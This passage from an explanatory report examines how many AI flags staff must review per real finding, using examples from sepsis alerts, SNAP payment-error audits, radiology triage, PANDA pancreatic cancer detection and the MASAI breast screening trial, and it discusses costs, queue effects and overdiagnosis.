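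The researchers compared the best threshold with two fixed ones, which flagged the top 20% and the top 40% of patients by risk score. The stricter one caught 66% of upcoming sepsis cases and gave false alarms for 19% of the other patients. The looser one caught 78%, with false alarms for 39%. At worst, the fixed thresholds lost 40% of the benefit, and the hospital would need about 67% more staff time to make up the loss, even though both look like reasonable choices for a hospital that wants to catch most cases without overwhelming its staff.

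The reason for the loss changes with staffing. When the physician assistant has little time, the fixed thresholds flag too many patients, and the assistant spends the shift checking people without sepsis. For the risk score from Epic, the hospitals' record-system supplier, the score-optimal threshold flags only the top 8%, or 16 patients. When the assistant has plenty of time, the fixed thresholds flag too few patients to fill it. At some staffing level in between, a fixed threshold happens to be right.

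The patient data are real, but the 10% and 60% figures came from a doctor on the research team, not from records of how staff responded. The simulation also splits the assistant's time at random between new alerts and patients already in treatment. Staff who put existing patients first would have even less time for new alerts, so crowding out would be worse.

A hospital that compares models on accuracy alone misses these effects. Medical reporting guidelines recommend a measure called net benefit, which weighs the benefit of treating patients who have a condition against the harm of treating those who don't. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate it when a hospital has limited resources.

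### Payment errors in food benefits

The thresholds above determine which people or claims get a flag. Generative AI can also point to the place in a file where something looks wrong, which should make each check quicker. Chohlas-Wood estimated the value of this for SNAP. The program's national payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together as a share of all benefits, was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

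The data come from state auditors, who investigate random samples of cases and record which part of each case was wrong and why. Chohlas-Wood trained the risk model on records from 2022 and 2023 and ran the simulation on records from 2024, counting errors of more than $56.

Chohlas-Wood simulated the flags from errors that auditors had recorded; no AI read any case files. Each error that an AI could plausibly detect had an 80% chance of being flagged, and Chohlas-Wood then added false flags until 80% of all flags were real. The review times and correction rates were also assumptions. The analysis valued staff time at $40 an hour and left out the cost of building the AI and the time that caseworkers spend correcting confirmed errors.

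In the 2024 records, 27 states (counting the District of Columbia) had error rates of 6% or higher, the level at which states will have to share benefit costs. Risk scores alone brought 25 of them below 6%, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two combined brought 26. The combination was cheaper than risk scores alone in 22 of the 25 states where both succeeded.

How much AI flags help depends on the kind of errors a state makes. In California, reviewing AI flags alone reached the target with about a tenth of the staff time needed with risk scores. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags while the error rate was still too high, and only a search of unflagged cases could lower it further.

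The sevenfold gap in cost between scores alone and the combination changes a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of risk scores alone, relative to scores plus flags |
|---|---|
| None | about 7 times |
| Checking a flag takes 10 minutes instead of 5 | 4.2 times |
| An ordinary check takes 5 minutes instead of 10 | 3.5 times |
| An ordinary check succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50% | 2.8 times |
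| Scores identify exactly which cases contain an error | 3.0 times |

The last row is the most informative. Even if a state knew which cases were wrong, its reviewers would still have to find the error in each one, which takes more work than checking a flag that points to it.

Chohlas-Wood did not separately vary the share of flags that are real. By the break-even rule, a five-minute flag check corrects more errors per hour than an ordinary check if its yield is more than about 31% of the ordinary check's. Flags could be wrong much more often than the simulation assumes and still be worth checking first. But the savings would shrink quickly as more flags were wrong, and at the 8.3% yield of the benefit office's looser AI, the sevenfold advantage would probably disappear.

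The file shows a wrong sum or a housing cost that the agency ignored, but not an undisclosed job. Chohlas-Wood also treats false information from claimants or the people who vouch for them as invisible, along with changes that the rules did not require anyone to report.

The line between detectable and undetectable errors is rough. One of the auditors' categories mixes incomplete and incorrect information, and Chohlas-Wood counts all of it as detectable even though some of those errors would not be. With a narrower list of detectable errors, AI flags alone brought only 14 of the 27 states below 6%. They brought all 27 below 6% when the list included unreported income, which assumes the agency had some other source of information about it.

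Invisible errors also mean that a case can still be wrong after staff have checked its flags. In the combined method, staff check only the flags in a flagged case, so if a case has a mistyped rent and an undisclosed job, they correct the rent and miss the job, which is the larger error. This is partly why the District of Columbia missed the target. It needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars, and the combined method eliminated 55%. In another version, staff also searched the unflagged parts of high-risk cases. That brought all 27 states below 6% but usually cost more.

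States have started using AI review before these questions are answered. Michigan wants AI to increase the number of SNAP cases it can review, as States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports. According to Blake, its system carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. That is about $8.60 per review, while ten minutes of staff time at Chohlas-Wood's rate would cost $6.67. If every review took that long, the state would barely cover its costs in the first month, although correcting an error might also prevent it from recurring for several more months. Michigan has not disclosed how often the system flags a correct case.

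Reviewers are there to stop false flags from reaching claimants. Michigan's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years, and the state later found that 93% of the 22,000 fraud decisions it re-examined involved no fraud, Blake reports. Flags that are correct only 7% of the time can be good enough for choosing which claims staff will check, but they are far too unreliable for accusing people of fraud.

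The error rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away. A state could meet its target by asking for so many documents that some eligible people give up. Chohlas-Wood's simulation does not measure this or the delay that checks before payment could cause, and the paper recommends measuring both in real trials.

### The order of the queue

If staff will eventually open every flag, the order affects only how soon they find each error. Chohlas-Wood tried three orders for AI flags in SNAP, including a random one. Nineteen states reached the target with each order, although the cost differed. When staff can't open every flag, the order determines which errors remain.

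The benefit office can gain a lot without changing its AI. Suppose staff start with the 20,000 claims they would have chosen themselves and first review those the looser AI also flagged. If the AI is as accurate on these claims as on the rest, it flags 2,700 of them, and 1,800 of those, or two in three, contain errors. Staff then spend their other 17,300 reviews on a random selection of the remaining flags, of which about 5.2%, or 906, contain errors. They correct about 2,165 errors in all, compared with 1,327 when they reviewed all the flags at random and 1,600 when they had no AI. The AI's 54,250 flags are the same as before. The improvement comes from combining them with staff's own selection, which draws on different information.

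A good order should also account for the size of the error and the time it takes to check. A flag with a 50% chance of revealing a £40 error is worth £20 on average, while one with a 10% chance of revealing a £500 error is worth £50, so staff with time for only one should open the second. An office that sorts by the AI's confidence would open the first. One of the orders in the SNAP simulation accounted for both size and time by ranking parts of a case by the dollars of error that an hour of checking had corrected in the past.

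Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, compared two orders for auditing decisions in a simulated disaster hospital. Language models allocated beds to pairs of patients who were identical except for one trait, such as nationality or religion, and other language models audited the decisions. An auditor that could review only one decision at each step reached 65.6% of the decisions that had treated a pair differently when it took them in order of arrival, and 91.7% when it first reviewed decisions that denied care or mentioned a protected trait. The share of biased decisions it caught rose from 56.2% to 79.2%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

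The auditors judged the decisions they reviewed just as well when they were overloaded as when they weren't. Arslan had expected otherwise, based on research on human auditors under time pressure. The models were all GPT-4o-mini, an old and small system, and nothing here indicates that people would do as well under overload.

In radiology, the order in which scans are read often matters more than how many are read, because the radiologist will eventually read every scan but a stroke patient can't wait. Triage software moves suspicious scans to the front. Thompson, Levine and colleagues calculated that this saves the most waiting time in busy departments with few staff (*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, 2023). Reordering doesn't give radiologists more time to read, so other patients wait longer.

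In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration simulated one radiologist who was busy 80% of the time. An AI looked for strokes caused by a blocked large artery, but no AI looked for subdural haemorrhage, an urgent bleed between the brain and the skull. Patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the AI wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without one. Patients with a bleed then waited up to about 15 minutes longer on average than they would have without the AI. When the AI raised more false flags, the stroke patients saved less time because they had to queue behind the false alarms, and the extra wait for patients with a bleed grew to about 50 minutes.

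Adding a second AI to detect subdural haemorrhage solved the problem for those patients but delayed patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, who had no AI of their own. They fell behind both groups that had one, even though the simulation ranked their condition as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage. Their waits shortened only when the researchers made the second AI less accurate, so that it flagged some of their scans by mistake. A hospital that tracked only the conditions its software targets would see shorter waits and miss this delay. The researchers have checked an earlier version of the simulation, with one AI, against real hospital data, but have not yet checked the version with several.

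Triage software only reorders scans that the radiologist would read anyway, but blanket review can also add items to the queue. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) gives a standard formula in which the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the time that reviewers are busy. The factor is 4 when they are busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If extra flags take a team from 90% to 95%, the average wait roughly doubles for everyone in the queue, including people whom the AI never flagged. At 100% the queue grows without limit. The delayed cancer diagnoses during the British blood-test trial may be an example of extra flags lengthening waits.

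When AI scores set the reading order, an abnormal X-ray with a low score goes to the back, and in a busy department new high-scoring cases keep arriving ahead of it. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) therefore proposes a maximum waiting time, after which an X-ray moves to the front whatever its score. Most of these X-rays will be normal, so limiting the wait for missed cases gives up some of the time saved for urgent patients.

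## What AI finds in scans that no one would have checked again

Triage software affects only how soon a radiologist reads a scan. Other AI tools can recheck scans that nobody plans to look at again because the report is signed. They can also check parts of a scan that nobody plans to examine, such as the pancreas when the scan was ordered to check the lungs. If a doctor confirms something new, the patient gains a finding that the usual process would have missed or delayed. Such findings are rare because a radiologist has already spotted most of what is there.

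### Comparing the scan with the signed report

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on 25,104 chest X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands. One program searched each image for seven kinds of problem, such as a nodule (a small spot that may be cancer) or a collapsed lung. Another extracted the findings from the radiologist's report. The software flagged 5,289 X-rays (21%) because the image seemed to show something that the report left out.

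A radiologist at the software company reviewed all the flags in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and sent 47 back to the hospitals. The hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35 as relevant misses, 25 of them nodules. One was an ovarian cancer metastasis in a patient whose X-ray a radiologist had reported as normal.

The company's radiologist reviewed 151 flags for each confirmed find, which took less than nine minutes at three seconds a flag. Many false flags were easy to dismiss. Some came from vague reports, with phrases such as "known extensive disease" that the software could not match to a specific finding. But three seconds may not be enough to judge a faint nodule, and nobody re-examined the 5,242 flags that the radiologist dismissed.

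Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023), in *Cross-Check QA*, describe a much stricter trigger for reviewing urgent CT scans. A person reviews the scan only if the radiologist's report is negative, the AI's result is positive and the radiologist never opened the AI's result. Out of more than 111,000 scans, 46 met all three conditions, and 26 of those contained a missed diagnosis. The last condition separates radiologists who overlooked the AI's result from those who saw it and disagreed. It keeps the number of reviews very low, but it also means that no one reviews the scan when a radiologist wrongly rejects a correct AI result.

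*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared AI output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and counted any difference in the presence, number, size or location of nodules. The two differed on 546 scans. A chest radiologist reviewed those scans and agreed with the original report on all but two.

### PANDA and pancreatic cancer

Pancreatic cancer kills most patients because doctors find it late. They usually look for it with a CT scan after injecting a contrast dye. Hospitals also do many CT scans without dye, for instance to screen for lung cancer, but radiologists can rarely see early pancreatic tumours on these. Damo Academy, the research arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, built an AI tool called PANDA to find them. Its engineers had a radiologist outline tumours on scans with dye, used software to copy the outlines onto the same patients' scans without dye, and trained PANDA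 on the result.

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, tested PANDA, an AI model, on the past scans of 20,530 consecutive patients in Shanghai. It detected five cancers and 26 other lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit. Among the first 16,420 patients, it flagged about 300, roughly half of whom had a pancreatic lesion. Doctors already knew about all but 26 of these lesions, and three of the 26 were cancers. That is about 12 flags for each new lesion and 100 for each new cancer.

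Few of the new finds led to treatment. Doctors had already discovered eight of the 26 lesions by the time of the study. The researchers invited the other patients for an MRI scan, but this was during the COVID-19 pandemic and only one came. Surgeons then removed a 1.5 cm tumour from that patient.

The best-known use of PANDA is at the Affiliated People's Hospital of Ningbo University, in eastern China. Since November 2024 the hospital has run it on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. Wang, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, reports that the tool analysed more than 180,000 scans and raised about 1,400 alerts. Zhu Kelei, who heads the hospital's pancreatic department, reviewed the alerts with a team and decided that about 300 needed follow-up. They found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. That is about 58 alerts and 12 or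 13 follow-ups for each cancer.

It isn't clear how many of these cancers doctors would have missed without PANDA. Twenty were ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common and deadliest type, and those patients had come to the hospital with complaints such as bloating or nausea. According to Zhu, several of their scans had raised no alarm until the AI flagged them, which suggests that the other scans had already raised concern. If "several" means six, the hospital reviewed more than 200 alerts for each cancer that had gone unnoticed. How much PANDA adds also depends on who read the scan first. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon at the University of California, San Diego, told Wang that some of the tumours in the 2023 study should have been "super obvious" to well-trained radiologists.

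The hospital's more recent figures are much higher. 夏's *AI医生的“全科时代”来了* (2026) reports that by early August 2026 PANDA had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early. Surgeons had operated on 38 of these patients with the aim of a cure. Scans had increased by a third since the earlier count, while cancers found had more than tripled, and 夏 does not explain why. The new count may include cancers that doctors already suspected, or diagnoses that took months to confirm. In November, 凤凰网's *AI对付癌症，已经快进到“看脸”了* (2026) still gave the figure as eight cancers in 40,000 scans. All of these counts come from news reports, and without a published trial report it is hard to tell what the hospital counts as a find.

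Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI tool used to detect pancreatic cancer in routine CT scans*, calculates that the Ningbo alerts included about 6.1 false positives per 1,000 scans, compared with one per 1,000 in the 2023 paper. But the paper's figure is for an upgraded version of PANDA, after the researchers had excluded flags on people with another abnormality in or near the pancreas. Without that adjustment, the original version wrongly flagged about ten people per 1,000. According to 陈 (2026), in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*, pancreatic cancer affects about one person in 10,000, so a specificity of 99% could mean 100 false alarms for every real case.

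### Many diseases in one scan

Because each of these diseases is rare, Damo Academy now runs several models on the same scan. Health officials in Yuhang, a district of Hangzhou, have used such a system since May 2026. *一次CT多种疾病同步筛查* (王, 吴 and 张, 2026) reports that the system examined 145,900 scans and marked more than 3,400 as high risk and about 10,500 as medium risk. Doctors confirmed 130 cases of cancer or other critical illness. If staff reviewed every marked scan, they reviewed about 107 for each confirmed case. One 66-year-old patient, who had come for a routine check-up for older people, had early stomach cancer.

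In Yuhang, AI flagged nearly one scan in ten. This share rises quickly as the software checks for more diseases. If it checks for ten diseases with a specificity of 99% each, and its mistakes are independent, 9.6% of healthy people will receive at least one false flag. With a specificity of 99.9% each, that falls to 1%.

Models for a single disease flag fewer scans for doctors to recheck. In a test on 27,000 people's scans, Damo Academy's bowel cancer model found five cancers that doctors had missed, with a specificity of 99.8%, 凤凰网 reports. That specificity implies about 54 false flags, or 11 for each missed cancer it found. The academy's liver model read scans with dye from more than 10,000 patients in two months and helped doctors catch 15 metastases they had overlooked, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026). Doctors changed the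 treatment of all 15 patients.

### Follow-up advice that nobody tracked

AI can also find errors by reading old reports. Radiologists at Parkland Health, a hospital system in Dallas, often recommend another scan in a few months. To put the patient on a list for staff to contact, they have to insert a template phrase in the report, and they often don't. Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes an AI agent that reads the reports for such recommendations. In a random sample of 10,000 reports, it correctly identified 513, while the template phrases caught 83. Its accuracy was 98.7%, so it made at most about 130 mistakes, and at least about four in five of its flags were right.

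The AI's flags for follow-up scans have a high yield because the radiologist has already made the medical judgement, and the AI only has to recognise the written recommendation. Over three months in which the agent ran without affecting care, it flagged 9,600 of about 120,000 imaging studies, compared with 1,145 flagged through template phrases. Following up the additional flags would mean contacting up to about 2,800 more patients a month. Some of them would have had the scan anyway, because the doctor who ordered the first one also reads the report. The study did not measure how many of the flagged patients went on to have the recommended scan.

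### Why some flags are so much better than others

| What the AI examined | Cases | Flags | Human reviews | Confirmed finds | Reviews per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules on CT, compared with reports | 650 | 546 | 546 | 2 | 273 |
| Chest X-rays, compared with reports | 25,104 | 5,289 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| CT scans in Yuhang, several diseases | 145,900 | about 13,900 | not reported | 130 | about 107 if staff reviewed every flag |
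| Past CT scans in Shanghai, pancreas | 16,420 | about 300 | about 300 | 26 new lesions, including 3 cancers | 12 (100 per cancer) |
| CT scans in Ningbo, pancreas | over 180,000 | about 1,400 | about 1,400 | about 24 cancers | 58 |
| Urgent CT scans, compared with reports | over 111,000 | not reported | 46 | 26 | 1.8 |
| Parkland reports, follow-up advice | 10,000 | at most about 640 | not reported | 513 | at most about 1.3 |

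Much of the variation comes from how many filters a flag passes through before anyone counts it. In the Dutch study, 0.7% of the software's flags led to a confirmed miss, compared with 74% of the cases that reached the hospitals' radiologists. A hospital that bought this service would see only the 74%, because the company's radiologist sorts the flags first. In Ningbo, the hospital's own specialists sort them. The same software would seem far more burdensome to a hospital that had to do this itself, especially if its staff spent three minutes rather than three seconds on each flag. Chekmeyan and colleagues sort the flags with software rules, which cost almost nothing to run.

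The share of AI flags that reviewers confirm also depends on the finding. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* used one supplier's software to recheck chest X-rays and CT scans at a single NHS trust in Britain, and two lead radiologists judged the flags. They confirmed 46% of flags for emphysema and 43% for a widened aorta, but 11.5% for blood clots in the lung, 9.2% for lung nodules and 5.6% for rib fractures. That is about two flags reviewed for each confirmed case of emphysema and 18 for each confirmed rib fracture.

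But a high yield does not always mean the findings are valuable. A radiologist may have noticed mild emphysema and not thought it worth mentioning, whereas an overlooked blood clot can kill. Topff and colleagues counted only misses that could change a patient's care, which lowered their yield. They found relevant abnormalities in 0.1% of cases, compared with 2.4% and 11.3% in two earlier studies they cite of X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. These differences probably reflect which X-rays the researchers selected and how they defined a relevant miss, as well as the skill of the radiologists.

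### The cost of following up

Cao and colleagues estimated what PANDA would cost if hospitals used it on the general population. About 13 adults in 100,000 have the most common type of pancreatic cancer. With a specificity of 99.9%, the tool would flag 11 of them along with 100 people who do not have it, a yield of about 10%, compared with 4.4% for mammography, according to the paper. Confirming one cancer would therefore take about ten follow-up examinations, which cost between $1,264 and $1,685 in total in Shanghai.

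Ningbo's results are close to this forecast if we count only the 300 people doctors selected for follow-up, about 8% of whom had cancer. At Shanghai prices, their examinations would have cost between $1,600 and $2,100 per cancer found. This excludes the specialists' time on the 1,400 alerts, the phone calls and any unnecessary operations. Examinations could also cost much more in Western countries.

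False alarms can also harm patients. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" and had invasive tests, only to learn that they were healthy. Patients probably never heard about the 1,100 alerts that doctors dismissed, so his concern applies to at most about 275 people, some of whom may have had another condition that needed care. It is still a serious concern for them, and the hospital has not reported how many had invasive tests or complications.

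Other patients never get the follow-up they need. Zhu said the hospital did not have enough staff to contact everyone, and that some patients may refuse to return because they suspect it of trying to make money.

### What the finds cannot tell us without a comparison group

Zhu told Wang that one could "100% say AI saved their lives". That may be true of some of the patients, but a list of finds can't prove it. A patient who will die of pancreatic cancer in January 2030 survives one year after diagnosis if doctors find the cancer in January 2029. If AI finds it in January 2028 and treatment doesn't help, the patient survives two years after diagnosis but still dies on the same day. Researchers call this apparent gain in survival lead-time bias. It will be a bigger problem as detection moves earlier. A model that Goenka helped study can detect signs of pancreatic cancer on routine scans more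 than a year before diagnosis, according to AGA's *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis*.

Screening also tends to catch slow-growing cancers, because they spend longer at a stage where a scan can reveal them and the patient still feels well. Those patients would have lived longer anyway. Both effects inflate the survival figures that people quote in favour of PANDA. Cao and colleagues cite a median survival of 9.8 years for high-risk people whose cancer regular screening found, compared with 1.5 years for other patients. 夏 reports that in a clinical trial in Shanghai, 90% of the screened group were alive after a year, compared with 49% of the control group. If those percentages count only people diagnosed with cancer, as seems likely, they are open to the same biases despite the control group. The fair comparison is between deaths among everyone whose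 scans AI checked and among similar people whose scans it did not.

Some lesions that AI finds would never have caused harm. 陈 describes a 75-year-old who had a scan to check the lungs. The scan did not show the tumour, but PANDA detected a widened pancreatic duct. Doctors found a 1.8 cm mass and removed it, and only one millimetre of it was cancer. The operation may have prevented an early death, or the patient might have died of something else before the cancer caused any symptoms. Nobody can tell from one case, but researchers could follow two large groups for years, one with AI review and one without. The group without AI should gradually catch up in diagnosed cancers as symptoms appear, and any gap that remains is overdiagnosis. The problem is probably smaller for pancreatic adenocarcinoma, which is usually fatal, than for the cysts that made up half of the 26 new lesions in Shanghai.

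A comparison group would also show how many invasive tests, operations and complications people have without AI. Otherwise a hospital can count the harm that follows AI flags but can't tell how much of it would have happened anyway.

Overdiagnosis is less of a worry for a few conditions, such as aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery that can kill within hours. Doctors often mistake it for back or stomach pain. Damo Academy's model looks for it on scans that patients with such complaints already have. 陈 reports that the model cut the share of dissections missed at first from 48.8% to 4.8%, and the average time to diagnosis from 4.3 hours to 1.7. Hospitals still have to count the false alarms.

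张 (2026), in *AI有望辅助肾癌早期筛查*, describes a University of Cambridge study of kidney cancer in which researchers ran their AI on scans from nearly 4,000 people in a Yorkshire screening trial. Doctors had already recorded who had cancer or needed monitoring, so the researchers could also count the AI's misses. The AI found all 13 confirmed cancers but missed four of the eight lesions that needed monitoring, none of them larger than 18 mm. The team estimates that having AI pick out suspicious scans for doctors to check could cut the cost of screening by about 44%, compared with radiologists reading every scan. The AI would then replace a human reading, so its misses would matter more than when it rechecks scans that doctors have already read.

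Randomised trials of AI in breast screening have comparison groups, but the main PANDA studies now under way do not. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists one that plans to screen 400,000 people aged 50 and over with yearly low-dose chest scans at five sites, including the Ningbo hospital. It will count false positives, unnecessary invasive tests and unnecessary surgery, with main results due at the end of 2030, but everyone in it gets the AI. In a smaller study of 5,000 people, listed by Syfrah (2024), two radiologists review each flag independently. It will record survival and harms, again only among people the AI flagged. A third study, at a hospital in Zhejiang province, plans to include 100,000 people, and doctors there will note lesions that may have been missed in ordinary care, according to Syfrah. That could at least show how many cancers nobody had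 noticed before the AI flagged them, a number that is missing from Ningbo.

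## Breast screening: whether finding more cancers means missing fewer

Breast screening has been studied with a comparison group, which the Ningbo hospital lacks. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI, then counted the cancers diagnosed after a normal result.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

Under the double reading that is common in Europe, difficult scans go either to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists look again together, or to arbitration, where another radiologist decides. If the scan still looks suspicious, the woman is invited back for more tests (a recall). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one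 extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. These cancers usually have a worse outlook than those found at screening. Counting them reveals errors among cases that everybody had passed, much as checking a random sample of unflagged claims does in the benefit office.

The interval cancer count is an imperfect measure of remaining errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%), so even perfect reading would have left about two-thirds of these cancers undetected. The count also leaves out cancers that readers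 overlooked and the next screening caught.

### Older software in American clinics

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection long before modern AI. The software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist could look at them again. In early studies, it marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked on past scans. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for the use of such software a few years later, and within about a decade clinics were using it on most screening mammograms.

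Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and others of clinics that introduced the software. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, rose by 34%, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, although the rise could have been chance. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise. Other studies found more false positives and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that the benefits did not justify using the software.

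The early studies tested whether the software could mark a cancer. They could not show whether a radiologist in a busy clinic, who sees many marks on healthy breasts, would act on a correct one. The software also saved no work, because the radiologist still read the whole scan and then checked the marks.

### The MASAI trial

In the Swedish trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), AI also determined how many radiologists read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.

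The software also marked suspicious spots on scans that scored 8 or above, but radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the scan themselves. It labelled about 1% of scans extra high risk, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the later interval cancers. The numbers of interval cancers below are calculated from the published rates.

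| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 without AI.

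The safety analysis of the first 80,000 women, by Lång and colleagues, helps to explain how. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 scans that scored 10, one for every 212 that scored 8 or 9, and one for about every 5,000 that scored 7 or less. In the comparison group, most second readings therefore went to scans that almost certainly showed no cancer. The researchers also let radiologists see the scores, hoping this would make them less quick to recall women with low scores and more alert when the score was high.

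The 44% saving is in the number of readings, and nobody measured the time saved. Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 scans an hour, screening the first 80,000 women this way would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work. The real saving is probably smaller, because the high-scoring scans that still get two readers are likely to take longer than average. The trial used one AI product, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all experienced. A programme with less experienced staff might not be able to drop the second reader as safely.

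### Why "no worse" is not "better"

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 41% of the time.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether the reading workload could be cut without missing many more cancers, and the researchers decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The top of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just under that limit, so the trial met its goal. It provides good evidence that the new procedure is not much worse than double reading, but only weak evidence that it misses fewer cancers.

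Some coverage of the study claimed more than the researchers did. The ecancer report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* stated that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, wrote of "significant decreases". The researchers described the study as "not powered to show superiority", in a passage quoted by Hall (2026) in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

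The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of subtypes with a poorer outlook (43 against 59). Chance could explain each of these differences, and some tumours are counted in more than one category, so the combined evidence is weaker than it seems. A modest real reduction is still more likely than an increase.

With interval cancers this rare, a standard calculation shows that a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 12% reduction. England began a trial in November 2026 that is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That would be too few women if interval cancers were as rare as in Sweden, but English women wait three years between screenings, compared with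 18 months to two years in Sweden, so more interval cancers have time to appear.

### The extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the drop should have been close to 76. Screening and interval cancers together totaled 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group, although random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each.

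Chance may account for part of the difference of 65. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected until at least the next screening. Some of these would have become dangerous, so finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment. Others may be cases of overdiagnosis.

The same problem affects the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, and finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a deadly one.

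In situ cancers are the main worry, because some of them never become invasive. Radiologists found 68 with AI and 45 without. This rise of about 0.43 per 1,000 women is close to what Fenton and others saw with the older software. Finding more of them did not reduce the number that appeared later, which was about seven with AI and four without. But the number of low-grade in situ cancers, the most likely to be harmless, was three in both groups.

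The number of invasive cancers found also rose, from 217 to 270, which did not happen with the older software. Of the 53 extra cancers, 33 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. But radiologists also found 16 triple-negative cancers, a fast-growing type, compared with six without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the extra cancers, mostly small and invasive, suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible for many of them, but *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that no analysis of the trial measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

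Estimates of overdiagnosis in ordinary screening vary with the method. Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* reports that a study of more than 57,000 women in Britain's programme put overdiagnosis at 3.7% of the cancers found at screening. AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* explains that an independent British panel got its best estimates from three old trials that did not invite the comparison group for screening at the end. Screening that group later would find harmless cancers there too, which would hide the difference between the groups.

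A long-term comparison, which PANDA lacks, could also answer the question for breast screening, as long as the comparison group's later screenings were done without AI too. If AI found the extra cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been found, the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds, especially large ones.

### GEMINI and the cost of an extra reading

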